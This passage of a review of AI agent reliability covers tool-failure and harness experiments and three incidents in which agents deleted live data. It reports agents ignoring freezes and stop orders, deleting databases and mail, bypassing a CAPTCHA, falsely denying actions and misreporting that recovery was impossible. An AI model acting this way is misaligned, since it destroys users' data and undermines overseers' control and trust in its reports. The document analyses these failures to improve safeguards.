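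One study simulated nine kinds of tool failure. Six produce an error message and prevent the call from running. The other three let the call run but return partial, outdated or false data without an error message. Seven models attempted ten sets of tasks, with a 40 per cent chance of failure on each call up to a limit of five. The model did worse in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points, although some of the smaller losses could be due to chance.

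The researchers tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B. One is a memory, added to the prompt, that lists substitute tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often agents have recovered from each error. The other is reinforcement learning on all three scenarios. Without either remedy, the model succeeded on 64.3 per cent of 402 new tasks when there were no failures and 20.1 per cent when there were. The memory alone raised success with failures to 36.9 per cent, and training alone raised it to 26.4 per cent. Using both raised it to 40.8 per cent and hardly changed success without failures.

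The memory raised success on average but may have done harm in some tasks. Success rose from 12.4 to 32.5 per cent in tasks with timeouts, but fell from 33.8 to 29.2 per cent in tasks with false data and no visible error. Advice about visible errors may distract an agent from invisible ones, though a drop of this size could also be chance. Training appeared to compensate, since the trained model with the memory reached 39.8 per cent in the tasks with false data.

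Altered results did the most harm in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, but the untrained model in these simulations coped better with false data than with timeouts. The scoring may explain the difference. A timeout here stops an order from changing, but false data affects only what the agent reads, so the order may still end up correct.

The memory would probably help less in deployment. Its estimates improved after every task because the benchmark showed whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed agent often cannot know. On a larger set that included the training tasks, success rose from 23.2 to 37.8 per cent with fixed estimates, and to 41.6 per cent when the estimates kept improving. The researchers also gave no reward for stopping correctly when nothing could work, so the study does not show whether agents can learn to give up.

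### Whether reliability has risen with capability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues draw on practice in safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means behaving the same way when a task is repeated, robustness means coping with changed conditions, predictability means recognising when failure is likely, and safety concerns how much harm failures do. They conclude that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable, so developers have to measure capability and reliability separately.

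Xu and colleagues' results agree with this. On average, the three most capable of their ten models lost less than half as much as the others, but the overall relationship between capability and loss was weak and could be due to chance. Models with similar abilities also differed greatly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general index of capability, but V4-Pro lost 4.4 per cent of its score on APEX-Agents and V4-Flash lost 46.6 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 lost 15.8 per cent. With only 25 tasks and one attempt at each version, luck affects all these figures, but it is unlikely to explain V4-Flash's fall from 88 to 47 points.

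Models seem to be growing less sensitive to new tool names. Tajdini and colleagues gave a tool's familiar name to a more expensive or slower equivalent and asked the model for the cheaper or faster one. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 63.7 to 24.2 per cent, but Qwen3.5-4B's fell only from 84.2 to 83.1. The newer model also reasons before it calls a tool, which may explain part of the difference. Interface drift lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by just 2.5 points. These results count against the prediction about small breaches, at least for tool names. The evidence against it is much weaker for false descriptions and altered results, which still cause far more capable models to fail.

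Success rates also don't measure how much work a model did to succeed. When Hunyuan-3-High succeeded despite altered inputs, it used 73 per cent more tokens on average than in its normal successes. A few very long runs caused the increase, while the typical run used about as many tokens as usual. A model may therefore tolerate a change only by doing much more work, which under the theory would not be a pure gain in robustness.

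Most of these experiments used small or older models. Of the seven experimental studies, only the one by Xu and colleagues tested mainly leading models from 2026, and newer versions have since replaced several of them. Zheng and colleagues tested a mixture of recent and older commercial models. The strongest evidence for the training methods, repairs and recovery memory comes from models with 3 to 35 billion parameters, and the schema study used a single tiny model. Most tests used simulated tools or required only a correctly written call, and no study changed the tools of a product while people were using it. Xu and colleagues used more realistic software, but they ran every model in the same harness, Codex CLI, so the models might rank differently in another.

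## Experiments that change the harness

Researchers have tested how much an agent's performance depends on its harness by swapping the whole harness, keeping the model the same, and comparing scores. Some conclude that the choice of harness often matters more than the choice of model, while others find that swapping the harness changes the score little more than rerunning the same test does.

### The evidence for a large effect

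Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, scores often vary at least as much between harnesses as between models of similar ability. Their reasoning comes from control theory. The harness builds all the context the model receives, and it determines whether a failed step is retried and how soon an error reaches the model. A better model makes fewer errors, but the harness still determines what happens after each one.

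The widest gaps they cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) describe in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. In one of its tests, models repair real faults in open-source software. They work either in SWE-Agent, which has its own interface for editing code across a repository, or in HAL Generalist, a multi-purpose harness with general tools:

| Model | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist |
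|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 6% |

The leaderboard's page, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, shows that each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this wide. Claude Opus 4.1's scores differed by 14 points between two runs with the same harness (54 and 68 per cent), but Sonnet 4.5's gap between harnesses is more than twice as large. The editing interface may not fully explain the gaps either. Sonnet 4.5's run cost $506 in SWE-Agent and $128 in HAL Generalist, so the model probably also did much more work in SWE-Agent.

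Some of the lowest scores seem to result from a faulty connection between the model and the harness rather than from a poor harness. The page lists o3 at 46 per cent in one harness and zero in the other, although the run that scored zero cost $586. Kapoor and colleagues warn that harnesses can fail silently. They also had to repair several harnesses after OpenAI removed an option from its API for o3 and o4-mini.

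Sonnet 4.5 also showed a less convincing gap on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. It scored 44 per cent in a specialised harness and 29 per cent in HAL Generalist, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. The difference is seven tasks out of 45, which could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 software repair tasks. They chose three models with similar leaderboard scores, built three harnesses, and ran each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or context compression. The improved one added retries and compression, and the full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier state.

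| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance between harnesses (along a row) averages 18.48 and the variance between models (down a column) averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of similar models and deliberately different harnesses, and leaving out the minimal harness cuts it by about half. The researchers do not claim that it holds generally. They also count six of nine possible reversals in the ranking of two models, but three of the six rest on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points from the minimal to the full harness are much harder to attribute to luck.

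Large gaps between harnesses also occur outside programming. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks, many of which mix languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code but 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1's four scores differed by at most 0.009. Each score is the best of three runs, which hides how much the runs varied. Counting the best attempt at each task instead shrinks Opus's gap from 0.225 to 0.141, so some of its failures in Codex were probably slips that it would not repeat every time.

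### What changes in a plain rerun

A model's score can vary between identical runs because the sampler picks tokens at random. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, therefore compared the score changes from switching harnesses with those from rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses. One, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and OpenCode have long system prompts, separate tools for editing and searching files, and automatic compression of long conversations.

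Rerunning the 45 hardest of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified changed a median of 13 per cent of outcomes. Switching the harness also changed 13 per cent, and switching the model changed 26 per cent.

A small calculation shows why a single comparison of two harnesses means little until the noise is known. Thirteen per cent of 45 tasks is about six. Suppose two runs of the same harness disagree on six tasks, and each of the six is equally likely to favour either run:

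| How the six tasks divide | Gap between the scores | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 points | 31% |
| 4 and 2 | 4.4 points | 47% |
| 5 and 1 | 8.9 points | 19% |
| 6 and 0 | 13.3 points | 3% |

More than two thirds of the time, the scores of two identical setups would differ by at least 4.4 points. A researcher who ran two harnesses once each and found a gap of 8.9 points would have little reason to conclude that the higher-scoring one was better.

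Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. On 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, it scored 3.4 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, a statistically significant difference on its own. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han found that no harness was consistently best. On the larger set, the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent averaged 0.2 points over four models, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Costs differed more. The most expensive harness cost 8 per cent more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash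 still used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, where it took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

Results on the benchmark Agents' Last Exam suggest the same conclusion. Liu and Han report that one model's scores in five harnesses spanned 4.9 points, while twelve models' scores in one harness spanned 16.8. Twelve scores would be expected to span about 40 per cent more than five if they varied equally, so the larger number of models explains only part of the difference. But most of these scores come from single runs, so some of the 4.9 points may be noise.

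A few pairings of model and harness did show real effects. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Thirty-four of Qwen's attempts in OpenCode ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not conclusive. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs.

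### Why the studies disagree

The harnesses that Liu and Han compared were finished products, while Zhang and colleagues compared a deliberately bare harness with a full one and stopped every run after 50 steps. That limit may have lowered the score of a harness in which the model wasted steps. Scores also depend on how well the harness is connected to the benchmark. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. A difference in scores that seems to come from a harness's design may therefore come from how well the researchers connected it.

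Harness effects also vary by benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 attempts from HAL and estimated how far two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. In simplified form, their measure is

```
agreement = V_shared / (V_shared + V_pairing + V_noise)
```

where V_shared is the variance between models that appears in both harnesses, V_pairing is the variance that arises because some models suit one harness better, and V_noise is the remaining variation. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, which tests the use of websites. On the first, the shared differences were nearly six times as large as the other two terms combined. On the second, they were less than a fifth as large. The estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. The 95 per cent interval for the lower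 figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

A harness that raised every model's score by the same amount would not reduce this agreement, so the choice of harness can matter a great deal to users without changing which model is best. CORE-Bench Hard can therefore have both high agreement and a 15-point gap for Sonnet 4.5.

Hardy and colleagues found that HAL ranks complete systems, each a model with its harness, more reliably than it ranks the models themselves. Its reliability is 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding tasks would barely improve the model rankings, because it would only measure the same few harnesses more precisely. On Online Mind2Web, even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

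The two studies also differ on whether the harness affects which tasks a model solves. In HAL's data it probably did, even when the model's overall score stayed similar. Liu and Han found no set of tasks on which one harness reliably did better, but their test had only 12 informative cases, and HAL's harnesses differ more in design.

### When a model suits a harness

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, looked for the causes of good and bad pairings. They tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. These are the results for two leading models on 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

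| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| The vendor's own | 49.2% (Claude Code) | 55.6% (Codex) |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers did not measure how much results vary between runs. Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks, so it could be due to chance. Its deficit in PI is 19 tasks, which is much too large to be due to chance.

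One task shows how a default time limit can decide the outcome. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image using the program GIMP. It left out the command that closes GIMP, so the program kept waiting for input. PI's command-line tool has no default time limit and the model had not set one, so the run received no further output and ended after 40 minutes with no image. In openJiuwen, the model made the same mistake, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model then identified the missing command, found that GIMP had already saved a correct image, and finished after 11 minutes in total. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may partly explain why it did so well there.

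To prevent endless loops, OpenHands stops a run after several identical failed actions. This rule ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly sent an edit command without the required content. In one task, the model had designed a working solution, but OpenHands stopped the run before the model had written any code. The same design succeeded in PI and openJiuwen. This fits the prediction that protective parts become sources of failure, although many of the stopped runs might have failed anyway.

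These cases also qualify the argument from control theory. Li and colleagues examined 192 responses to failures in ten pairs of runs, and the model started 180 of them without a prompt from the harness. The harness mattered mainly because it determined whether a usable error message reached the model. As in the Kimi K2 case, the decisive faults were in the exchange between two layers.

### Training inside one harness

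Training could make a model depend on a particular harness. Suppose a developer trains a model with reinforcement learning in a harness that stops every command after five minutes. The model loses little reward when it doesn't set a time limit, so training does little to teach it to set one. In a harness without a default limit, the same omission could ruin a run. The model could also come to rely on the training harness's tool names, error messages or automatic retries.

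The most direct evidence comes from a study by Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, which Liu and Han cite. Models fine-tuned on recordings from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the original models' scores varied far less between harnesses. The AgentLM models' performance similarly collapsed when researchers renamed their tools.

Li and colleagues cite two further studies. In one, agents trained in a minimal harness performed much worse when their tools changed. In the other, reinforcement learning raised one model's score by 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its vendor's harness, and by 22.6 points in Codex. The model may have learned to use Qwen Code in earlier training but not Codex, though a low starting score in Codex could have other causes.

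If commercial models depended strongly on their vendors' harnesses, they should usually do best in them. The results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code, well above its scores in three other harnesses, and Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks. But GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hardest repair tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, compared with 19 to 23 in the others. This is an indirect test, because vendors may train their models in many harnesses.

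### Harnesses and rule-following

A harness can affect whether an agent follows rules as well as whether it completes tasks. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. Four open models, each run in five harnesses, handled 156 customer cases under rules based mostly on European law, such as a 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan.

The pipeline harness looks up all the relevant records in advance and asks the model for a list of actions and a message to the customer. In the tool loop, the model makes its own lookups, with the bank's manual in its prompt. The other three harnesses are versions of the tool loop. One makes the model search for the rules, one adds a long customer history, and one has a second copy of the model review each action. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent neither broke a rule nor refused something it should have done:

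| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Rules by search | Long history | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen's best and worst results are 11.5 points apart, and it ranks first with a reviewer but last when it has to search for the rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's results differ by only 1.9 points. The harness clearly affects Qwen, but a test of whether the effect differs between models fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Averaged over the models, the harnesses differ by 4.8 points. This fits an earlier study of six models, cited by Huyut, in which the harness explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in safety scores.

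When the search failed to return the relevant rule, agents broke rules in 17.1 per cent of cases, compared with 10.3 per cent when it succeeded. No harness stopped agents from miscounting days. They kept approving loan withdrawals after the deadline, and the reviewer did no better on these cases, perhaps because it made the same mistake.

The output format also affected how often the agent falsely denied its actions. In about a quarter of the violations, it told the customer that it had not taken an action that it had taken. The proportion was 41 per cent in the pipeline, where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several cases it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message, but it had already listed the forbidden withdrawal. Huyut notes that the customer's scripted reply assumed a refusal and may have encouraged false denials, so the percentages are approximate.

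Li and colleagues describe how a harness can also change a model's conduct by automatically prompting it to continue. When GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off a website, it stopped in three harnesses and asked the user to solve the puzzle. One of these harnesses, openJiuwen, then sent the model an automatic message to continue. After two such messages, the model installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and completed the task. The benchmark gave full marks to this run and zero to the other two.

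### Thin and thick harnesses

A thin harness gives the model a few general tools and leaves most decisions to it. A thick one adds specialised tools, planning, checks and automatic recovery. Zhang and colleagues reject the view that better models will make thick harnesses unnecessary by managing their own context and correcting their own errors. One of their reasons is that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, but this is weak evidence because developers may add features that do little. They also cite a study in which automated improvements to a harness raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7 to 77.0 per cent, which is better evidence that harness design still matters.

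A thick harness can make the model almost irrelevant, at least when a programmer can specify every step in advance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test of collecting trade data in which the harness handled retries, duplicates, page turns and submission. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The original scoring also gave invented records the same marks as correct ones. When the researchers left these decisions to the models and checked whether the records were correct, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

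Thin harnesses now perform very well at software repair. On 1 September 2026, the top three results in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) were between 96.2 and 97.0 per cent, and all used mini-SWE-agent, a thin harness. These results do not show whether a thicker harness would have done better, and scores this high leave little room for improvement. SWE-bench's default ranking also uses mini-SWE-agent for every model, which makes the models easier to compare but does not test other harnesses.

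Liu and Han tested this more directly. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hardest tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, or its command line, changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task. These results count against the prediction that small breaches of a protocol do great damage, since capable models performed about equally well with quite different sets of tools.

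The best harness for a model depends on more than the model's strength. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are both leading models, yet on Terminal-Bench 4 the thin PI harness gave GPT its best result and Claude its worst. Weaker models did not always need more support, either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model in Liu and Han's comparison, solved 13 to 15 of the hardest repair tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 10 or 11 in the thicker harnesses. When Liu and Han turned off its reasoning, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not fall in the other two, so thick harnesses may help more when a model does not reason first. However, the 11-point drop amounts to five of 45 tasks and could be chance.

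A few basic features may matter more than the total number of features. In openJiuwen, a prompt to recheck every requirement appeared in 54 of Kimi K3's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it decided the outcome in none of the pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined. In one task, the model spent seven more turns checking its work against the same faulty test and again reported success. Resuming a response after it reached the length limit did affect outcomes, as did a default time limit on commands. A thin harness can include both, because neither requires the harness to plan the task or judge the model's work.

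## Coding and email agents that deleted live data

Researchers can reset a benchmark environment after an agent fails a task, but people also connect agents to working databases, cloud servers and mailboxes, where one command can destroy something they need. In three incidents between July 2025 and February 2026, an agent deleted live data or a running system. The public accounts vary in quality, but they show fairly well which layers stood between the model's output and the damage.

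### Replit's agent and a shared database

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, used it to build an application and posted about his progress. On the ninth day the agent deleted the application's live database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports the loss of records for 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

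Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes. According to Analytics India Magazine, a file of directives for the agent contained the rule "No more changes without explicit permission." SaaStr's account adds that the agent kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Those warnings may have concerned a different fault, because The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's remark about them just after describing how the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

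The agent could change the live records because the application used a single database for both development and production (the version that real users rely on). SaaStr admits it had never considered this possibility. In later messages, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when queries returned nothing, and had assumed that its change to the database would be safe. Such explanations are weak evidence because a model generates them afterwards, and they may not describe what caused the earlier output. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of prompts, and doubts that a quickly built test project should be called "production".

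No software enforced the ban on changes. The harness passed the rule to the model as text and ran the model's command, and the database accepted it. Lemkin later wrote that users of such products cannot enforce a freeze. He said the agent broke a new freeze seconds after that post.

Lemkin recovered the data with a rollback, although the agent had told him recovery was impossible because every version of the database was gone. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already stated that a rollback also reverses database changes, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's message.

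Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he also promised a refund and a postmortem. Replit's current documentation describes a stricter design, in which the agent cannot modify the production database and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database reach production only after the user publishes the application and approves the changes. Live data can still be lost if the agent renames a column and the user does not confirm the new name when publishing, because Replit then drops the data in that column.

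### Amazon's Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers of Amazon's cloud business what they are spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours. These people said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

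The exact instruction to Kiro is not public. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before every action. Neither Amazon nor the newspaper explains whether the engineer had turned these requests off or approved the deletion, and neither mentions any lost data. AWS restored the service.

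Amazon published a rebuttal the day after the report. It attributed the outage to user error, a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services, and prompted no customer inquiries. The company had already told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

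Amazon also says it is "entirely false" that a second event of this kind affected AWS. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the event took place elsewhere in Amazon. The Financial Times had written that neither disruption came close to the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025.

Amazon has a good case on the main point, because a narrower role would have made the deletion fail whatever Kiro proposed. Amazon's main remedy, mandatory peer review for access to production systems, fits its diagnosis. A company that discovers a gap in its access controls would be expected to close it, though The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* presents it as awkward that Amazon introduced this safeguard only after the incident.

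Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage is the weaker part of its reply. It is true, but it leaves open how likely a person with the same permissions would have been to delete the whole environment. Answering that would require error rates for similar changes by agents and by people, which Amazon does not provide. Amazon also gives no duration except "brief" and does not deny that Kiro carried out the deletion. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, complains that Amazon pushes its engineers to use AI tools and then blames them for supervising the tools badly.

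### OpenClaw and a researcher's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked it to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison reproduces, ended with "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had handled this well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox it began moving messages to the trash.

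The agent worked by running terminal commands, including those of a Gmail tool, so it could discard mail as well as read it. A note in one command gave the target as all mail older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep. Yue asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and shut it down there.

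Yue blamed compaction, in which the harness replaces old messages with a summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. This is plausible, since shortening a conversation had also harmed Codex and Claude Code, but nobody has confirmed it independently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to Yue, and CoClaw notes that the public documents do not establish it.

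Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The summary the harness wrote during compaction would show whether her instruction survived.

Compaction may have removed the original instruction, but it does not explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The harness may have held them back while commands were running, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. It is also unclear how much mail she lost. The AI Incident Database records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them.

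### Accidents as constraints that nobody enforced

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents in modern systems happen without any component breaking, because the system as a whole fails to enforce a constraint, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft.

In Leveson's model, each constraint is enforced by a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation. The controller sends commands to the process below it and receives feedback. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. If that picture is wrong, even a competent controller can give a dangerous command. Leveson lists four kinds of unsafe control. A controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give one that is dangerous, give one at the wrong time or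 in the wrong order, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. A correct command can also fail because the process below does not carry it out.

Development work in Lemkin's project was not supposed to change live records. Lemkin stated this constraint, but no layer of the system enforced it, even though each piece of software worked as designed. The people involved also mistakenly thought they were working on a copy.

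Leveson's model fits the other incidents about as well. AWS had given an engineer a role with more permissions than the company realised. Yue had based her understanding of the agent on its behaviour with a small inbox, and when she correctly ordered it to stop, the order did not take effect.

Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times also matters less under this model. "User error" and "AI error" both describe a mistake at one point in the system, and people and models will both make mistakes. Leveson would ask why a single mistake could take down the service. Amazon's new peer review rule addresses that problem, whichever side is right about the cause.

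A weakness of this approach is that after any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that would have prevented it. The approach is more useful before an accident. In Leveson's method for this, called system-theoretic process analysis, an analyst goes through every command a controller can give and works out how each could become unsafe. One of an email agent's commands is to trash a message. Checking that command against the four kinds of unsafe control would raise the possibility that the agent trashes mail without approval and that it keeps going after the user has told it to stop, both of which happened to Yue.

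These incidents partly support the prediction that parts added for efficiency or protection become sources of failure. Compaction would be a good example if Yue's explanation is correct. But Lemkin lost data because Replit had not yet added a protection that is standard in other software, and the immediate problem at AWS was also a control that was missing or too loose.

### Where a check has to sit

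A constraint needs a layer that can enforce it. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), a paper on computer networks, Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark asked which layer should make sure that a file arrives intact when one computer sends it to another.

Even a perfectly reliable network cannot guarantee that a file is stored intact, because the file can also be damaged on the disk, in memory or in the software that copies it, and the network cannot detect this damage. The receiving computer therefore has to read the stored file back and calculate a checksum, a short number that almost any change to the file would alter. If this differs from the sender's checksum, the sender tries again. With this check, the transfer no longer depends on the network being perfect. Checks inside the network can still save time, because they catch many errors before the sender has to repeat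 a whole file.

Saltzer and colleagues illustrate this with a fault in an MIT network that checked data on every link. About once in every million bytes, one gateway swapped a pair of bytes while copying data within its own memory, which the link checks missed. Over time, these errors damaged an operating system's source files, and the owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printouts.

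Their general conclusion is that a function belongs with the parties that have the knowledge to perform it completely. Their paper concerns communication, not permissions, so it applies to deletion only by analogy, but the reasoning carries over. Whether a deletion is right depends on what data the command will destroy and whether the responsible person wants it gone. The database holds the information about the first, and only the person can settle the second. A harness between them works from the text of a command, which may reveal neither.

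A harness that blocks commands containing the word "delete" would not stop `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes the whole database. Prisma, which makes the tool, says the command was meant for starting afresh during development. Older versions of the tool suggested it whenever the database got into a state they could not manage. An agent that followed that suggestion could destroy the data without any attacker or unusual reasoning by the model.

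### Four ways to stop one deletion

Suppose an agent working on Lemkin's application is about to run a command that would empty the table of executives. Developers could have set up any of these controls:

| Control | What enforces it | How data could still disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | Only the model's training | The model breaks the rule, or the harness has removed it from the context |
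| Confirmation step | The harness and the person who answers | The person does not know what the command affects, or has chosen to allow everything |
| Read-only credential | The database | The agent obtains another credential that allows changes |
| Separate backup | A system that the agent cannot reach | The deletion goes ahead and destroys all changes since the last copy |

Like the network checks that Saltzer and colleagues describe, a prompt rule reduces the number of dangerous attempts but doesn't guarantee that there will be none. A small chance of failure on each decision adds up over many decisions, as it does with repeated injection attempts. Better models break rules less often, but long-running agents also make more decisions.

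A confirmation step asks for approval from the person who knows what they want, but that person may not know what the command will do. In the Replit case, a request to approve a change to "the database" might have looked harmless to someone who believed the live records were elsewhere. To warn them, the request would have to name the live database and the number of records at risk. People can also rely for information on the tool they are supposed to check. Quinn quotes Amazon's description of a later incident on its shopping site, in which an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from outdated documentation.

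Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that approving operations one at a time is the wrong level of control, because many acceptable steps can add up to a disaster. This fits the case of Yue's inbox, where trashing any one old email was trivial and a limit on the total number would have been more useful than asking about each one. The argument fits the Replit case less well, because the damage there seems to have come from a change to the database that a single check could have blocked.

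If an agent has a read-only credential, the database rejects any command to change or delete data, regardless of what the prompt contains or what the harness lets through. This would have suited Yue's request, because an agent that only makes suggestions doesn't need permission to change a mailbox. A read-only credential also blocks useful changes, so Replit gives its agent a development database that it can edit freely. Kiro's task required changes to a live system, so AWS would have needed narrower permissions, such as a role that could update the environment but not delete it. Such boundaries also need testing, since OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that agents had left the test environments meant to contain them.

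Of these controls, only a backup still helps after a deletion, and it has to be out of the agent's reach. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder of another company posting as lifeof_jer, describes how a coding agent deleted a production database and its volume-level backups with a single request to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone watching to step in. The backups could have protected against a broken disk, but the same request could delete both them and the original data.

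Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that Replit's checkpoints include connected databases as well as code. Under the end-to-end argument, reading the documentation or asking the agent is probably not a strict enough test of this. Someone has to restore a copy and compare it with the original, much as the receiving computer in a file transfer reads back its file.

### How recovery tools do in real use

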